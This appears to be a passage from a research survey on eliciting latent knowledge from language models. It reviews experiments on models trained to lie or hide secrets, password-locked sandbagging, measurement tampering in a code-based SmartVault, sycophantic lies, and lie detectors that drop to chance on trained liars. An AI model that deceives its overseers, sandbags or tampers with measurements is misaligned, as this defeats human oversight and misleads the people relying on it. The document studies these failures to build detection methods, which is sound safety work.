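Filling the prompt with examples did little to draw out planted secrets but worked well on censored ones. When Casademunt and colleagues put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt, the models revealed much more. The two experiments used different kinds of examples and different models, so they are not directly comparable. The results still weaken one argument for private-fact experiments, which is that researchers can rule out a technique that fails on a planted secret.

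Further training on honest answers to unrelated questions also worked. Over ten attempts at each question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave 26% of the facts before this training and 73% after it. The new training data did not mention the censored subjects, so the model must have had the facts already. A third technique dropped the usual chat format and had the model continue an ordinary document. The researchers also tried two of the techniques, this one and the 16 examples, on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Both raised honesty sharply on all three.

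It is less clear whether the techniques made the models more honest. Putting ordinary chat in the prompt also helped, even when it had nothing to do with telling the truth, as did further training on a standard set of chat examples. Casademunt and colleagues conclude that some of their best techniques work by interfering with the model's ability to hide things. No technique removed all false statements.

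A censored model could also tell whether one of its own replies was false almost as accurately as GPT-4.1 mini could, when the reply was presented as another system's. Simple probes on the activations did nearly as well for the smaller model. The models could recognise their own false answers, so those answers were evidently not due to a lack of knowledge.

Censored facts avoid the objection that researchers have planted something artificially easy to find, but they are further from ELK in another respect because the overseer can look them up. Casademunt and colleagues also preferred questions that a model sometimes answered truthfully. The model could clearly express those answers, so this selection favoured unwillingness as the explanation when it didn't give them.

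The experiment also could not detect a human simulator. The models had to continue a document in which a censored speaker gives the official line and an unbiased speaker then answers the same question, so they supplied what an unbiased, well-informed person would say. That answer is correct about 1989 because well-informed people know what happened. On a question that no person could answer, the same technique would produce only an imaginary expert's best guess.

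### Models that read activations

The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder produce lists of words or features that someone must interpret, whereas the reporter in the original ELK report answers questions in ordinary language. Karvonen and colleagues built something close to this reporter, which they call an Activation Oracle. It is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question about them as input.

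The process begins when the target model reads some text and the researchers record its activations. They then write a question for the oracle, preceded by one placeholder symbol for each recorded activation. Early in the oracle's own processing, they add the recorded values at the placeholders. If **h** is the oracle's activation at a placeholder and **v** is the one recorded from the target, the oracle continues with

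**h** + ‖**h**‖ · **v** / ‖**v**‖

where ‖**h**‖ is the length of **h**. The scaling gives the addition the same length as the activation already there, so the oracle can accept recordings of very different sizes. The oracle starts out as a copy of the target model, which presumably helps it make sense of them.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. In some, it answers questions about the instructions the target model was following, such as what tone they called for. In others, it answers yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true. In the rest, it predicts up to 20 words or word fragments that came just before or after the part of the text the activations came from. Researchers can make any number of these last examples from ordinary text, because nobody has to label them.

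Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on the models from October 2025, although none of its training examples came from a secret-keeping model. They used a single question for each kind of secret. The oracle found the forbidden word 21% of the time on direct questions, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique for reading activations. It scored 59% on the encoded instruction, compared with 52%. It also did at least as well as the best prompting techniques on two of the three secrets.

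The oracle is often wrong, and the reader can't tell when from its answers. Its developers did not train it to express doubt, so it usually answers even when it has little information. They also describe it as a black box. It does not show which part of the activations an answer came from, so the overseer has to trust a second model.

### An answer that did not need the activations

An oracle that reads a model's activations can answer correctly without revealing anything about that model. Suppose the target model reads a film review, and the oracle has to say from the activations whether the review is positive. The activations contain a lot of information about the review's words, so the oracle might reconstruct the review and judge it for itself. Researchers call this text inversion. The oracle would give the same answer even if the target model had never worked out whether the review was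 positive.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes a simple control for this, which is to give the reader the original text without the activations. If the reader does just as well, the task doesn't require privileged information, meaning information inside the target model that can't be recovered from its input. The activations appeared to add nothing on some of the tasks from earlier studies.

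The same group designed a test in which the prompt text could not reveal the answer, and Karvonen and colleagues later rebuilt it. The target model trains on 500 short biographies and interviews for each of 100 imaginary people, with details such as their favourite food and board game. It then reads a prompt that contains only a name. A reader that reconstructs the prompt recovers only that name, so it has to find the favourite food in what the target model recalled.

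In the original test, an earlier type of reader did not do significantly better than chance. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles for open models got about 14% right, compared with about 5% for an untrained version. The oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. These scores are low, but it is unclear how high they could have been. The open target models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the imaginary people correctly, yet did little better than chance when the same questions had yes/no answers. Their knowledge may therefore not have been in the activations in a form a reader could use.

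The secret-keeping models are a mixed case because their secrets are stored in different places. The forbidden word and the user's gender exist only in the weights, so an oracle that reconstructed a direct question would not find them there. The encoded instruction is in the prompt, so an oracle could recover the string, decode it and get the right answer without extracting the target model's interpretation.

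*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text inversion as one reason these readers are hard to evaluate. It proposes better training conversations and inputs from several layers at once, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better task for the unlabelled part of training.

### How the control applies to the human simulator

The human simulator in the SmartVault works much like text inversion, because it answers from the footage and ignores what the predictor has inferred. It too could take the predictor's activations as input and use them only to reconstruct the video.

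The control from the privileged-information study can therefore test for this kind of simulator. Developers would train one reporter with access to the predictor and another with access to only the footage and the actions. If both answered all checkable questions equally well, the developers would have no evidence that the first was using the predictor's knowledge. If the first did better, it must be getting something from the predictor that the second could not infer from the footage and actions alone.

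A better score would not prove that the reporter was honest. In the test with imaginary people, someone who had read the biographies could name everyone's favourite food. A reporter that gave the answers this person would give would get full marks, just as the best-human-inference reporter does with the operator's labels. The control can therefore rule out a reporter that simulates an observer who sees only the prompt, but not one that simulates the best-informed human.

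The oracle's training doesn't settle the question either. When it learns to judge whether a statement is true, the labels reflect what the dataset's builders believed. It also learns to predict the surrounding words, and there the label is the text itself, so human mistakes can't make it wrong. But asking about the surrounding words is like asking the SmartVault's reporter what the next frame of video will show. Even perfect answers wouldn't tell the owner whether the camera showed what was really happening.

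Comparing a reader's answers only with the truth can also mislead, because a reader that is smarter than its target can be right when the target is wrong. An honest report of the target's knowledge would include the target's mistake. To find out whose view the reader is reporting, researchers need cases where the target model and a well-informed person disagree, and they need to know what each believes. Experiments that probe models trained to make systematic errors provide some of these cases.

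## Models that give false answers or predict tampered sensors

To check whether a method detects a model's knowledge or only the answer it is about to give, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers in a known way while still representing the right ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such models to test ELK in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained each "quirky" model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob".

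### Bob's mistakes

The researchers wrote twelve sets of two-choice questions. Each set has correct answers, a rule that produces Bob's answers, and a measure of difficulty. The researchers wanted Bob's errors to look like plausible human mistakes, so they did not just reverse the correct answers. Four of the sets work as follows.

| Question | When the model says "yes" or "true" to Bob | What makes a question hard |
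|---|---|---|
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | The city is east of Greenwich | A small population |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | It is the region's largest city | A small population |
| Is this sum correct? | The first digit of the result is one too high | Large numbers |
| Did this person write this book? | The first name is right | Few ratings on Goodreads |

Sydney is east of Greenwich, so the model places it in the Northern Hemisphere for Bob and in the Southern Hemisphere for Alice. Tokyo is both northern and eastern, so Bob's rule happens to give the right answer.

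Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each set separately, producing 96 quirky models. They then trained probes on the models' activations for Alice's questions, using the correct answers as labels, and tested the probes on Bob's questions. Each probe multiplies the activations in one layer by learned weights and adds the results to get a score.

The most demanding test trained a probe on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The easy questions represent cases that people can label, while the hard ones represent cases where the model's answer is unreliable and no person could correct it.

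### How much of the truth the probes recovered

The researchers scored each probe by its AUROC. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true item than to a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. They then calculated what share of the gap between false and truthful behaviour the probe had closed:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

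The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers to Bob's questions, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the correct answers to Alice's questions. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, which recovers about 75% of the gap between them. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

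This method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, runs the model on each question twice, once with each possible answer, and trains a probe on both sets of activations. On hard questions, it recovered 92% of the gap for the hemisphere set but only 40% for a science set. The models had barely learned Bob's errors on the capitals set and the authors set, so there was almost no gap to recover for either.

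Most of the remaining shortfall seemed to come from the probes' training, not from missing information. In another test, a probe trained directly on the correct answers to Bob's questions recovered 98% of the gap. The activations therefore contained the truth almost as clearly when the model was answering Bob falsely as when it was answering Alice, but probes trained on the labels for Alice's easy questions did not always find it.

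### Two rules that fit the same labels

On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could fit all its labels by learning to detect either one. Mallen and colleagues point out this ambiguity, which resembles the choice between the two reporters in the SmartVault.

Probes in the middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth when the name changed to Bob, while those in later layers sometimes switched to the model's false answer. A plausible explanation is that the model first computes the true answer, then converts it into the one that suits the name. Early layers contained little information about either the truth or the model's answer.

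An overseer could not test every layer on Bob's questions, because that would require knowing the answers. The researchers therefore chose a layer using only Alice's questions. They took the earliest layer whose probe beat chance by at least 95% as much as the best layer's probe did. A real overseer could use this rule, although the researchers adopted it after seeing that middle layers worked better.

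They also trained probes on Bob's wrong answers and tested them on Alice's questions. Again, the probes did not follow the model's output. The activations seem to contain both the truth and Bob's version whichever name is in the prompt, so which one a probe picks up depends on its training labels. An overseer whose labels followed Bob's rule could get Bob's answer from the probe to a question that the model was answering correctly.

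In several of the sets, the prompt asks what the named person believes, for example "Does Bob think that Sydney is in the Northern Hemisphere?" If Bob confuses north with east, "yes" is arguably an honest answer about Bob, and the model is acting more as a human simulator than as a liar. The experiment shows that a simple probe can often find the truth inside a model trained to answer this way.

The experiment can't rule out a better-informed simulator, because a probe could get every one of Bob's questions right by always reporting what Alice would say.

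The researchers also tried to detect when the model had stopped giving true answers, without determining what the true answers were. They recorded the probes' outputs at all layers on Alice's easy questions and flagged any question whose outputs were far from the usual pattern. They used no examples of Bob to build this detector, yet its best version distinguished his hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. The method is a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection, the approach ARC turned to after its contest.

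### A vault made of computer code

The quirky models involve no sensors. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is closer to the original example. It describes measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements at once to create the illusion of a good result.

One of their four datasets turns the SmartVault into short programs in the language Python. Each program starts with a list, the vault, that contains an object called a diamond. Code written for a protector and a robber then changes the list and other parts of the program. At the end, three sensors check the brightest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether a printed description of the contents includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the sensors are fooled like this:

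1. The protector adds a rock that is as hard as a diamond.
2. The protector rewrites the function that measures shine so that it always returns the value for a diamond, and rewrites the description so that it always mentions one.
3. The robber removes the diamond.

All three sensors now indicate that the diamond is there, but it is gone. The researchers call this a fake positive. In a real positive, the sensors give the same readings and the diamond is still there.

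The programs come from 29 easy templates and 76 hard ones. The easy templates never fool all the sensors, so programs made only from them form a trusted set where the sensors can be trusted. The untrusted set, which also uses the hard templates, has 20,000 programs. Of these, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives. The detector's developers are not allowed to see which are which.

A small model learns to predict the sensor readings from the program text. The task is to turn this predictor into a detector that gives real positives higher scores than fake ones. Roger and colleagues also measure success by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen real positive scores higher than a randomly chosen fake one.

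### Four ways to detect tampering

A detector trained only on the trusted set could learn the wrong rule, because the set's 5,000 programs fit "the diamond is there" and "all the sensors indicate a diamond" equally well. If it learned the second rule, it would make no errors in training but would then accept all 2,000 fake positives in the untrusted set.

Roger and colleagues therefore tried methods that also use the unlabelled programs. Their most successful method relies on tampering that fools only some of the sensors. If two sensors detect a diamond and the third does not, somebody has probably interfered. They trained a probe to tell such cases from trusted ones, hoping it would also recognise tampering that had fooled every sensor.

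| Method | How it works | AUROC on the vault | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of tampering | Trains a probe to separate trusted cases from cases where the sensors disagree | 0.93 | Better than simple methods on two of three |
| "Dirtiness" | Trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fakes look strangest | 0.91 | Better than simple methods on two of three |
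| Concept erasure | Removes the activations' signal for "all sensors positive", then trains a probe on trusted cases | Better than simple methods | Better than simple methods on the stories |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | Retrains the overall prediction without the untrusted cases where all sensors are positive | 0.89 | No clear benefit |

The other datasets are stories about an AI that must make a profit and may deceive its auditors, a convoluted text-rewriting task, and computer functions that can pass their tests despite being wrong. No method beat the simplest ones on the function dataset. Roger and colleagues think this may be because an honest programming mistake also makes a function pass some tests and fail others, so inconsistent results there do not indicate tampering.

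The researchers describe the vault results inconsistently, writing in one place that no method came close to a probe trained on the true answers and in another that four methods did. Either way, the leading methods learned a good deal about tampering without any labelled examples of it, and they worked about as well on kinds of tampering that the researchers had left out of training.

The scores of real and fake positives formed two overlapping groups, so the researchers could estimate a cut-off for rejecting programs without using labels. When they aimed to let through 5% of the fakes, the two best methods let through 3.8% and 3.5%. They warn that real data might not separate into two groups as clearly.

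### Why these tests come closer to the SmartVault

In the story debates, the debaters can quote from a text that the judge doesn't have. In the Python vault, the developers can read the same program as the predictor, but they lack labels for exactly those programs in which the sensors may give false readings. Like the SmartVault owner, the overseer has to decide whether a good-looking result is real.

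The trusted set contains no labelled tampering. This makes the test stricter than the operator strategy in the original ELK report, where a person labels such cases. Roger and colleagues leave these examples out because people may be unable to create convincing tampering that they also understand, and because labels that depend on one more measurement would fail if someone faked that measurement too.

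They also decided against asking a large language model whether the diamond was there, although this would have solved some of their datasets. They expect that once models can understand more than people, such a question will tend to elicit what humans would think. Models learn from text written by people, and no text pairs the question about the diamond with an answer that required superhuman understanding. The researchers' smaller models had instead learned to predict measurements and did not already give the answer in words, so the researchers had to find another way to extract it.

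The two projects have different weaknesses. Mallen and colleagues note that Roger and colleagues never trained their models on the truth, and consider this less like overseeing a capable system. Quirky models are trained on the truth through Alice's answers, but a model that predicts sensor readings might do so without representing the diamond. Roger and colleagues designed their data so that accurate predictions should require representing it, but they acknowledge that no simple test can confirm this.

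Another reason for this doubt is that the predictor did almost as well when the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters. They take this as a hint that the model mostly found patterns in the data and made little use of what it knew about Python.

### Limits of both experiments

A person could answer every question in either experiment. Anyone could look up the location of Sydney in an atlas, and a programmer could find out whether the diamond was in the vault by running the program and inspecting the list. The labels are missing only because the researchers withhold them, so the best-human-inference reporter would answer every question correctly in both experiments.

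These experiments also involve little or no ontology mismatch. "Northern" and "true" are concepts people already hold, and a linear probe could find something corresponding to them. The diamond in the Python vault is a precisely defined object.

The researchers also built in the errors themselves. Bob's rules are short, and a single name triggers them. A model that had learned to satisfy its evaluators through long training might represent the difference between what is true and what they approve of less neatly. No one trained these models to avoid detection either. Roger and colleagues used fixed programs and left open what would happen if an AI learned to tamper in ways their detectors miss.

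The models were small even by the standards of 2023. The largest quirky model had 12 billion parameters, and the vault's main predictor had 350 million. Testing on small models may not overstate how well the probes work, since Mallen and colleagues found that probes recovered more of the gap in more capable models. But that trend covers a narrow range, and all of these models are now far behind the best systems.

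Roger and colleagues claim more for their problem than the experiments can support. They think reliably detecting tampering would solve narrow ELK in nearly all ordinary cases, because people can usually measure the short-term outcomes they care about if nobody interferes. Their example is an AI that runs a power plant and might tamper with the electricity meters. They exclude tasks that people can't break down into such outcomes. If an AI had strong intuitions about a research problem but could not explain them, even a perfect tampering detector would not reveal that it was withholding its best ideas.

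### Models that lie for different reasons

Researchers have since tested larger models and more varied kinds of dishonesty. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) keeps the basic restriction of the earlier experiments. Its methods could use general examples of truth and honesty, but no labels from the situations in which the model lied.

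They used five situations. In one, which is similar to the quirky models, they trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to solve mathematics problems as well as a stronger model when the prompt contained a password, and only as well as a weaker model otherwise. In another, an unmodified Claude gave wrong answers when a user seemed to want help with something harmful, such as stealing a neighbour's Wi-Fi password. Two more used models trained to hide an encoded instruction or a secret goal.

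*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy. It compares a model's answer under pressure to lie with its answer without that pressure. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times counts as inaccurate but not dishonest.

The simplest way to detect lies was to quote a model's statement back to it and ask whether it was true, which gave an average AUROC of 0.82. Further training on unrelated examples of honesty raised this to 0.88. Probes trained to detect truth did worse than both methods. Casademunt and colleagues also found the simple question hard to beat in their study of censored models. Honesty training made this check slightly more accurate for only one of their two main models.

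Asking a model to judge its own statements works only if the model is willing to judge them correctly. Wang and colleagues note that they trained some models to lie but not to defend those lies when acting as a lie detector. The method would also not protect against a human simulator.

The password experiment also shows how hard it is to establish what a model believes. When Claude gives an incorrect solution without the password, it might know that the solution is wrong, or it might be confused. For evidence that it knows, Wang and colleagues had the model write the user's next message. The imagined user objected to 77% of the incorrect solutions, but also to 40% of the correct ones. They call their evidence on this point significant but not definitive.

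### Whether the test models believe otherwise

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) focus on this doubt in *Did you lie?*, a study for the UK's AI Security Institute. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to call the sky green might come to believe it, or might say it as a reflex. In either case, a lie detector would be right not to flag the statement. They surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

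The secret-keeping models that hide the user's gender show this problem. Cooney and colleagues gave them new tasks in which gender matters, such as translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, where the verb form depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The model that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to treat the user as female still treated the user as male 23% of the time. It had used its secret well on the original two-option questions, so a belief can look firm on one kind of question and much weaker on another.

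For a better test, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that write out their reasoning before answering. In that reasoning, a model might note that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this. The researchers kept only training examples whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. After this training, the newer of their two base models used the intended gender in 78% of the new tasks.

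They tested three detectors that don't read the reasoning. The Apollo probe, named after the research group whose method it follows, checks the model's activations for signs of deception while it answers. A second probe reads the activations after someone asks the model "did you lie?". The third detector uses the model's replies to 50 unrelated yes/no questions, checking for a pattern in how strongly the model favours each reply. The table shows median results for models prompted to lie and then for the 13 trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.50.

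| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC stayed well above chance. The probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. The researchers had set it using ordinary conversations, as an overseer with no known examples of lies would have to do. Better labels would fix this, but there are none in the cases ELK is about.

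The drop has more than one cause. When the researchers told the original models in a prompt to keep the gender secret, without training them to, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions also did badly. The "did you lie?" probe did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so the training probably caused its drop.

Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars. The researchers had selected for reasoning that revealed the belief, so this result partly reflects how they built the test. They point out that an experimenter has to detect a secret belief to show that a model holds it, so experiments can only test liars that somebody can already catch in at least one setting. This circularity applies to much of this research, and it would exclude a SmartVault whose knowledge of tampering never appeared in words.

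In tests on 31 models with up to a trillion parameters, all four methods detected prompted lies better in more capable models. This is encouraging for probes in general, but Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors could at most contribute to a wider audit and are far from supporting confident claims about what a model believes.

### Truth probes on new kinds of question

The case for truth probes also depends on whether a probe trained on one kind of question works on another. Mallen and colleagues changed the name in the prompt and the difficulty of the questions between training and testing, but kept the subject the same. ELK would require a probe trained on questions people can label to work on questions they can't, which is a much larger change.

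Probes cope with some changes in the data better than others. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though better with "and". *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes generally failed on new tasks in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Probes for different tasks mostly relied on quite different patterns in the activations, and they transferred only where the patterns were similar.

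Adding the word "not" to a statement can make a probe misjudge whether it is true. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes in layers 4 to 10 judged simple facts almost perfectly but misjudged nearly every negated fact. These probes had presumably learned something that correlates with truth in simple sentences, such as whether the words belong together. The fault disappeared in the middle layers, which fits what Mallen and colleagues found. Near-perfect results on labelled questions therefore don't guarantee that a probe tracks truth.

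*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares how several changes within medicine affect linear probes. Rewriting questions in a different style did little harm. Switching to another collection of exam questions did more harm than changing the style or the medical specialty. Both collections contained the same general type of question, so an overseer might not have expected a problem.

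The failure most relevant to ELK involves sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four but did not detect sycophantic lies. They transferred to sycophantic lies substantially better in versions of the model not yet trained to be chat assistants. Chat training therefore seems to make the model represent sycophantic lies differently from other falsehoods.

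A sycophantic answer matches what a person already believes, so it is the closest thing in these tests to the output of a human simulator. A probe that catches ordinary falsehoods but misses sycophantic ones would fail in the case most important to ELK. The result does not prove that the activations lack a signal common to all kinds of falsehood, because a probe trained on one kind can miss a more general signal.

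## Finding what a model knows without labels, or with labels only for easy questions

Researchers who plant a secret or train a model to lie decide in advance what the model knows. Other researchers try to bring out whatever a model has learned in ordinary training. Some of them use no labels, which is called unsupervised elicitation. Some use easy-to-hard generalization, which means training on questions humans can label and testing on questions they cannot.

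Working without labels is attractive for ELK because, if people supply no answers, nothing in the data rewards a human simulator for agreeing with them. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) similarly notes that the best-known unsupervised method does not assume that a model's view of the truth matches human labels.

### Using the logic of "yes" and "no"

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced that method and named it contrast-consistent search (CCS). It trains a probe on a model's activations using only the fact that a statement and its opposite cannot both be true. It has four steps:

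1. The researchers turn each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. They run the model on both statements and record its activations.
3. They subtract the average activation of all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and do the same for "no". Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word came last.
4. They train the probe to give each statement a probability of being true, *p*₊ for "yes" and *p*₋ for "no", with as small a loss as possible.

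The loss for one question is

(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + (min{*p*₊, *p*₋})²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would let the probe answer 0.5 to everything. The second term prevents this, because it is zero only when at least one statement gets a probability of zero. If the probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.04. A probe that tracked the truth perfectly would give 1 to the true statement and 0 to the false one, so its loss would be zero.

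Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was 71.2% accurate. Asking the models directly gave 67.2% accuracy, after correcting for any bias towards one answer. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

A small test by Burns and colleagues came closer to the purpose of ELK. They put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to try to make the model give wrong answers too. This did not work on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model did not fall (82.1% before and 83.8% after). In this one case, CCS recovered correct answers that the model had stopped giving.

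In *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns hopes that unsupervised methods might eventually recover a model's superhuman beliefs.

### Other rules that fit just as well

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any rule that sorts questions into two groups has a loss of zero, as truth does. The table shows why, using the probabilities that three different probes might assign for two questions.

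| Rule the probe follows | "Are cats mammals?" | "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | Yes 1, No 0 | Yes 0, No 1 | 0 |
| Whether the question contains a number | Yes 0, No 1 | Yes 1, No 0 | 0 |
| What someone who believes every sum would say | Yes 1, No 0 | Yes 1, No 0 | 0 |

Answering "no" to both questions also has a loss of zero, because the loss compares the two statements in each pair only with each other, not with the facts. For 100 questions, 2¹⁰⁰ sets of answers have a loss of zero, and only one of them is entirely correct.

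The second row is the exact reverse of the truth. This is a practical problem because even a probe that separates true statements from false ones perfectly does not show which group is true. Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers. They described a way to identify the true group without labels, using statements joined by "and", but did not use it in their main results.

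The proof shows that these rival probes exist, but not that training will find them. A probe that responded only to whether the question contains a number would give both statements in a pair the same probability, and its loss would be high. To follow the rule in the second row, a probe must respond to the number and the final word in combination. A simple probe can do that only if the model's activations represent the combination. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit of the proof and ran experiments to see which rules the probes learn in practice.

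### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Most of these experiments used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. In the first, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt's text. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many CCS probes identified the added word 100% of the time, but others, which differed only in their random starting values, did not.

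The researchers then replaced the random word with a person's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did badly at predicting whether the review was actually positive or negative.

Alice's opinion was less obvious in another experiment, where the task was to identify the topic of a short text. The prompt contained examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism, but it did not include her answer for the final text. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. They did well on all other topics, so they had learned the task. Two standard methods, one that finds the main direction of variation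 in the activations and one that sorts them into two clusters, were still mostly right about companies.

Farquhar and colleagues say they do not know whether a probe that matches Alice's opinion represents her belief. When the prompt states the opinion, the probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. That explanation fits the company experiment less easily, because no opinion on the final text is stated there.

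A probe trained with labels worked well throughout, so the correct answers were still in the activations. The unsupervised methods had instead found whatever was most prominent there. The logical relation between "yes" and "no" also seems to contribute less to CCS's results than its inventors thought, because CCS largely gave the same answers as the method that looks for the main direction of variation, which ignores that relation.

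### What the model knows and what someone would say

Burns expected that few features of a model would behave as consistently as truth does, so people might be able to list the candidates and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model that predicts Internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Each set of beliefs can be consistent, so a stricter test of consistency might not exclude it.

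Removing human labels removes one reason a reporter might learn to imitate people, but it does nothing to favor honest answers, so training could still produce the human simulator instead of the direct translator. Suppose the SmartVault's owner sees a diamond on the screen and believes that the diamond is on the pedestal, that the camera works and that no robber has left with the diamond. These beliefs are consistent with one another even if all of them are false. A method that searches for consistent answers could find them as easily as it finds the truth, and would select them if the predictor represented them more prominently.

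In a companion post, *Discussion: Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, the researchers put the chance that CCS would not directly help with alignment at over 95%, and the chance that the wider class of methods based on consistency would not at 70%.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to make the search more specific. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a whole set of examples. It scores the labels by

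*α* × (sum of the log probability of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where *α* sets the weight of the first part. That part rewards "mutual predictability", meaning that the model could guess any one label from the rest. The second part prevents trivial solutions, such as marking everything "true".

The researchers illustrate the idea with four claims. Two are that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and the other two are the reverse of these. Logical consistency requires each claim and its reverse to have different labels, but it doesn't link the claim about honesty to the claim about code. Mutual predictability links them because a model that has a concept of harmlessness will tend to mark both as true.

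The algorithm starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score. It also keeps some changes that lower the score, which helps it escape a bad start, but it does this less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of CCS and of training on the labels that came with each dataset. The labels for the last task came from individual annotators and were less reliable.

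| Task | Dataset labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, it performed as well as a version trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Their first account of the work, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, reported that an assistant based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart. Other Claude models graded the replies in both cases, so these results show which replies the graders preferred, not which assistant was more truthful.

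ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. In one test with pairs of poems, the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance because nothing about good poetry suggests that rule. ICM may still be able to find a human simulator's answers, because a model trained on human writing very likely represents what people think is true, and labels that followed people's shared mistakes could predict one another very well.

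*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical condition for these methods to work: the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generates the data. That seems plausible for school maths problems, but it is much less clear for questions whose true answers no person could have written down.

### A task on which people do badly

One of Wen and colleagues' experiments used a task that people find hard. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to say which the man wrote. Five annotators got about 60% right, and ICM got about 80%, the same as training on the correct labels. The researchers could score the answers because the bloggers had stated their gender.

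In this test, unlike most experiments on eliciting knowledge, the correct answers come from a source other than the judgment of people who see the same evidence as the model. A reporter that imitated the annotators would have scored 60%, which would have revealed the imitation. The test still does not rule out the best-human-inference reporter, because people with time and statistical software could do much better than five people reading quickly.

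The model may also have had little knowledge that direct questions failed to elicit. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the model scored about 75% when they simply asked it and about 78% after it had seen correctly labelled examples. Wen and colleagues had reported a larger gap, perhaps because of how they formatted their prompts.

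Shrivastava and colleagues also found that much simpler techniques came close to ICM on other tasks. One was to put the model's own answers back into its prompt as examples and ask again. They had trouble reproducing ICM. In one attempt, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They could not fairly stop at the peak, because an overseer without labels would not know when accuracy was highest.

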